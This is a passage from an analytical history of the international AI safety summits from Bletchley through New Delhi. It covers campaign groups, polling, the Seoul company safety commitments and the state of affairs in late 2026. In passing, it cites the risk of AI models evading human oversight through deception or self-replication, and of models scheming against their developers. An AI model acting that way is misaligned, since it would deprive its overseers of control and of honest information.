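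They had said beforehand how they would grade the summit. It would be "insufficient" if it endorsed voluntary measures and left companies free to keep scaling, "adequate" if everyone present acknowledged the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit scaling, and "excellent" if governments also agreed on concrete limits. Bletchley was insufficient by this scale, which fits Control AI's angry response to a declaration that did not mention extinction.

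Control AI also campaigned in London, on a larger scale than the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which was putting up a few billboards of its own. Part of its case was that the public agreed with it. YouGov carried out a poll for the group on 18 and 19 October, and Control AI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) gave these results:

| Proposal, as Control AI worded it | Support | Opposition |
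|---|---|---|
| A global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Requiring companies to register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Preventing AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | Not given |
| An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | Not given |
| Slowing down the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

Support was 74% for preventing a rapid advance to superhuman AI but 60% for preventing superhuman AI outright. Miotti and Wasil quoted the higher figure without the word "rapidly", which made public opposition sound more absolute than it was. Control AI's summary also paraphrased the questions and left out the sample size.

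The main result does seem stable. In Control AI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), another YouGov survey, 60% again supported prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans. The survey sampled 2,344 adults, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. The UK government's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, commissioned before the summit, found widespread support in nine countries for safety testing, a much milder measure than a ban.

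PauseAI made the most immediate demand, calling on its protest page for an "immediate and indefinite" pause, although Perrigo described the group as seeking a temporary one. It praised Britain for holding the summit but criticised the lack of urgency. Clifford had said a pause would be premature and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting. PauseAI replied that the government was relying on forecasts made before ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the predicted date of the first human-level AI had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months.

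Much of this argument is about timing. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, told Time he saw no evidence of catastrophic harm from models the size of GPT-4. But he thought the industry would have to consider a pause very seriously at some point in the next five years or so, as models became up to a thousand times larger. He and PauseAI could agree on the circumstances that would justify a pause and still disagree about whether to begin one in November 2023.

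The open letter that Leahy had signed was more patient. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, organised it, and the other signatories included Bengio, Tegmark, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng and a member of Anthropic's board. The text, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposed four components:

- international limits on the computing power used to train any one model, which would fall over time as algorithms improved;
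- a shared laboratory for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN;
- access to AI models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits, to reduce the incentive to race;
- a commission to monitor compliance.

The usual reply to such proposals, that a first summit could never have agreed a treaty, is surely true, and it is a fair answer to anyone who expected an immediate international pause. It is less effective against the letter, whose organisers asked the summit only to set up a working group to draft a blueprint, according to PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). Under Control AI's own timetable, governments would consider a treaty at a second summit after six months and sign it within a year.

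PauseAI came to see the meeting as a necessary stage. In *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, the group accepted that Bletchley had produced no binding treaty but noted that governments had acknowledged the problem of control. It argued that countries have to meet in person to negotiate a treaty, as they did for the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Leahy meant something similar by groundwork. The governments did not set up the working group, but the UK government recorded in the chair's summary that participants had raised "more ambitious policies" and agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France.

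## What was expected of Seoul and what followed

Much of the praise for Bletchley, including Mowshowitz's, depended on what would come next. South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the first of the two promised summits in Seoul and online on 21 and 22 May 2024.

### What people wanted from the second summit

Whittlestone was pleased with the progress at Bletchley and thought governments now had to build on it, according to Mowshowitz's *On the UK Summit*. Before the summit, her think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had written in *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* that it was excited by the idea of moving discussions of AI governance towards enforcement.

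Heim ended his review of Bletchley by saying it was time to "build & implement", and he hoped to see regulation next. He pointed out that the computing power used for training doubled roughly every six months, the length of time until the next summit.

In a November 2023 article for the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted governments to use the next two summits to build a consensus on international regulation and to agree which standards had to be international and which they could leave to each country. He wrote that most of the world had been absent from Bletchley and that countries in the Global South would need to be represented. He worried that without momentum the summit would prove to be a "flashy spectacle".

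At GovAI, Garfinkel and colleagues worried about how international forums decay. Governments notice how much effort others put in, so if a few start sending junior officials and signing bland statements, the rest tend to follow. Ambition spreads in the same way. They therefore thought Seoul's main task was to convince governments that the series deserved their effort, and they suggested some ways to do it:

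- present early findings from the State of the Science report;
- have companies promise to keep updating their safety policies, and to follow them;
- launch a working group on whether the world needed new international institutions for AI.

South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had already called at Bletchley for an AI organisation under the United Nations, as CSIS reported.

The hosts had described the Seoul meeting as a "mini virtual summit", which PauseAI considered an unambitious response to alarming evidence. The group protested on 13 May to persuade ministers to attend and to start negotiating a treaty for a pause.

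On 20 May, the day before the summit, the Future of Life Institute called for "compatible binding guardrails" and credible outside evaluations of advanced models (Bello, 2024, *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*). But its key recommendation was that the AI safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, as a step towards an international agency. This was a much smaller request than the mandatory audits in the declaration Brakel had drafted for Bletchley, and governments could plausibly have agreed to it at a two-day meeting.

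### The scientists' assessment

The journal Science published a harsher assessment on the same day, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had released a first version in October 2023, just before Bletchley. The 25 authors, who included Russell, Krueger and Yao, welcomed governments' first steps on frontier AI but concluded that existing plans "fall critically short" given how fast the technology was improving.

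The article does not mention Bletchley by name, but the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), describes progress since the Bletchley summit as "insufficient". In it, co-author Philip Torr wanted governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Russell complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies.

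Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability. Strict requirements would apply at once if progress was fast and relax if it slowed. Governments could therefore agree on the rules without first agreeing on a forecast. Developers would also have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. This approach, already used in aviation, would put the burden of proof on the company, as Miotti and Wasil had demanded, but without a fixed cap on computing power.

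Such a system needs regulators with money and expertise. The University of Oxford noted that the American AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, while the US Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion.

The scientists accepted that laws would take time. In the meantime, they said, companies should publish detailed "if-then" commitments, setting out which safety measures they would take if a model showed particular dangerous abilities. Independent experts would scrutinise the commitments, and regulators would draw on the best ones to write rules that applied to everyone.

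### What Seoul produced

The next day, 16 companies agreed to something close to that stopgap. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, which took place in February 2025. In its framework or alongside it, the company would:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them;
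- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and in the extreme case not develop or release the model at all;
- explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders played in checking its work.

The third promise addresses one of Miotti and Wasil's objections to responsible scaling policies, which was that a company need not say what it will do once it finds a danger. Their objection to self-policing still applies, because each company decides whether it has crossed its own thresholds. A company could also withhold details from the public if they were commercially sensitive enough.

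The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, so the promises covered companies well beyond the seven that had published policies before Bletchley.

On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and aimed to have proposals ready to discuss in France. Their examples of AI abilities that could pose such risks were helping someone make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight through deception or self-replication. The second example was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control".

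China attended but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

Ten countries and the European Union separately affirmed the importance of cooperating on safety research, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Bengio's team had released an interim version of the scientific report on 17 May. It covered malicious use, malfunctions including loss of control, and wider effects on society.

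### How the safety community received it

Zach Stein-Perlman tracks AI companies' safety practices. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that part of him thought the company commitments were "amazing", and that he could not think of a better promise short of every company adopting one specific policy. But he saw almost nobody reading the existing policies closely or checking whether companies followed them. If a company published a meaningless framework, people might not notice.

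He then went through the commitments and judged that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had so far done anything about thresholds, safeguards or plans for what to do if a model reached a threshold. Even these three had gaps. OpenAI, for example, had just released GPT-4o, citing its own safety framework, but had not published the test results. He also regretted that the commitments left out models that scheme against their developers and the risks of a company using a powerful model internally before releasing it.

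One commenter on his post compared the signatories to badly run water companies that agree to write plans for sewage spills. The commenter argued that the plans might reduce the risk only a little, but a government could later require the companies to publish their risk assessments and dare them to back out. Another commenter doubted that company policies were the right foundation, because policymakers starting from first principles might write something stronger.

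PauseAI was less patient and said that companies had ignored their earlier voluntary commitments. The Center for AI Safety used the headline "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36*.

PauseAI had evidence for its complaint. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British institute the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

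CSIS, a Washington think tank outside the safety community that had also assessed Bletchley, judged in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the meeting had achieved its goal of continuing the momentum. Whether that counts as success depends on what the momentum was meant to achieve. The table compares the main expectations with the results announced by 22 May 2024.

| Expectation | Who wanted it | Result at Seoul | Verdict |
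|---|---|---|---|
| Build on Bletchley's momentum | Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2023 | A new ministerial statement and promises from 16 companies | Met |
| Early findings from the scientific report | Garfinkel and colleagues, before Seoul | Interim report released on 17 May | Met |
| Company promises to update and follow safety policies | Garfinkel and colleagues, before Seoul | Promises to publish frameworks and explain changes, but not to present updates at every summit | Partly met |
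| Implementation, then regulation | Heim, November 2023 | Company commitments and plans for shared thresholds, but no new rules | Partly met |
| A coordinator for the safety institutes | Bello, 20 May 2024 | A statement on cooperation, but no coordinator | Partly met |
| A consensus around international regulation | Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2023 | An ambition to develop proposals on thresholds | Not met |
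| Wider representation of the Global South | Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2023 | Mexico joined, but Brazil did not sign | Not met |
| A working group on new international institutions | Garfinkel and colleagues, before Seoul | None announced | Not met |
| Binding guardrails | Bello and Bengio and colleagues, 20 May 2024 | Voluntary commitments only | Not met |
| Negotiations on a treaty for a pause | PauseAI, May 2024 | None | Not met |

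The Seoul summit achieved what required only a signature or a publication, but nothing that would have required a government to give up some freedom of action. It did not even produce a coordinator for bodies that already wanted to work together.

### Paris and New Delhi

In November 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes met in San Francisco. Its initial members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. PauseAI considered China's absence a missed opportunity because it thought cooperation between China and the United States mattered most.

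PauseAI expected little from the French summit. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the AI Action Summit, and had made safety one of five themes. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had compared worries about AI safety to the millennium bug.

The Future of Life Institute was more hopeful. It sent the organisers interim recommendations in November 2024. The final version, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), was published on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. In it, Bello reviewed progress since Bletchley and found "meaningful steps forward" nationally and internationally. She counted the Seoul commitments, the scientific report and the network of institutes among them. She also listed a report by a United Nations advisory body, the Global Digital Compact that the UN adopted in September 2024, and the European Union's AI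 Act, which had entered into force that August.

This assessment is hard to reconcile with the scientists' verdict of "insufficient", though Bello was counting steps, while the scientists were comparing those steps with the speed of AI progress. The summits deserve only part of the credit for the steps Bello listed. The main binding one was the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, two years before Bletchley.

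Bello's requests were close to those the institute had made in May. She still wanted a coordinating body for the safety institutes, this time with a global research fund. She asked France to persuade leading companies to accept independent verification, and to turn an emerging consensus among Chinese and Western experts into red lines on abilities such as deception and self-replication. She also hoped that countries outside Europe would give the Seoul commitments a legal basis.

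Many of the people who had praised Bletchley still supported the series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 3 February 2025) credited the series' early achievements partly to its regular schedule and unusual format. Its co-authors included Garfinkel, Bengio, Bello and Trager. In 2023 Trager had found no roadmap in the Bletchley Declaration, which the paper now listed as an achievement. The paper also listed the scientific report, so Bengio was partly assessing his own work. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block* was more cautious, and expected Paris to show whether the process could deliver on safety.

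RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, judged in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the Paris summit had "pivoted to boosterism" and abandoned the caution of the earlier meetings. It thought the summit had exposed deep divisions at a time when the heads of leading companies were warning that human-level AI might be close. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the closing statement. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that civil society groups were disappointed by the emphasis on opportunity, and it considered the future of the Seoul commitments an open question.

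Garfinkel and colleagues had feared that governments would gradually lose interest. The change in Paris was faster, and it came more from hosts and governments with different priorities than from a loss of interest. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving "safety" out of the title.

### The record by the end of 2026

Some companies signed the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute put the total at 20 signatories. Their central promise was to publish a safety policy, but in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted only twelve companies that had published one. Even if all twelve had signed the commitments, METR's count means at least eight signatories had not kept that promise.

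Twelve companies is still far more than the one that had such a policy before Bletchley. METR's comparison and the Future of Life Institute's index of companies also provide some of the scrutiny that Stein-Perlman found missing. According to the Montreal institute, China's AI Safety Commitments reflect the Seoul ones. This suggests that voluntary promises can spread even where diplomacy has stalled.

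The British and American institutes have diverged. By November 2026 the American one had drawn closer to the White House, while the British one had kept its purpose and gained the access to models that companies had been slow to provide in 2024. That month, Cavanaugh and Camilleri called the British institute "highly effective" and wrote that the decision to create it looked shrewder by the day. They noted that safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. They also warned that the institute's access to new models was under threat.

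This is the best evidence for those who praised Bletchley as groundwork. It also supports the critics' point about powers, since the institute still has no right to see any model after three years of good work.

The scientific report has fared best of everything that governments promised at Bletchley. Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025, with the backing of 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. In his foreword, Bengio traced its mandate to Bletchley and explained that the writers had narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The report has continued through changes of government in Britain and the United States, perhaps because supporting it requires little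 of governments.

Britain has meanwhile gone back to seeking pledges from AI companies. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December). King Charles had started the negotiations two months earlier by inviting companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text.

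The same month, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. The London think tank said this would require the United States and China to take part. Both had signed the Bletchley declaration, but China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris.
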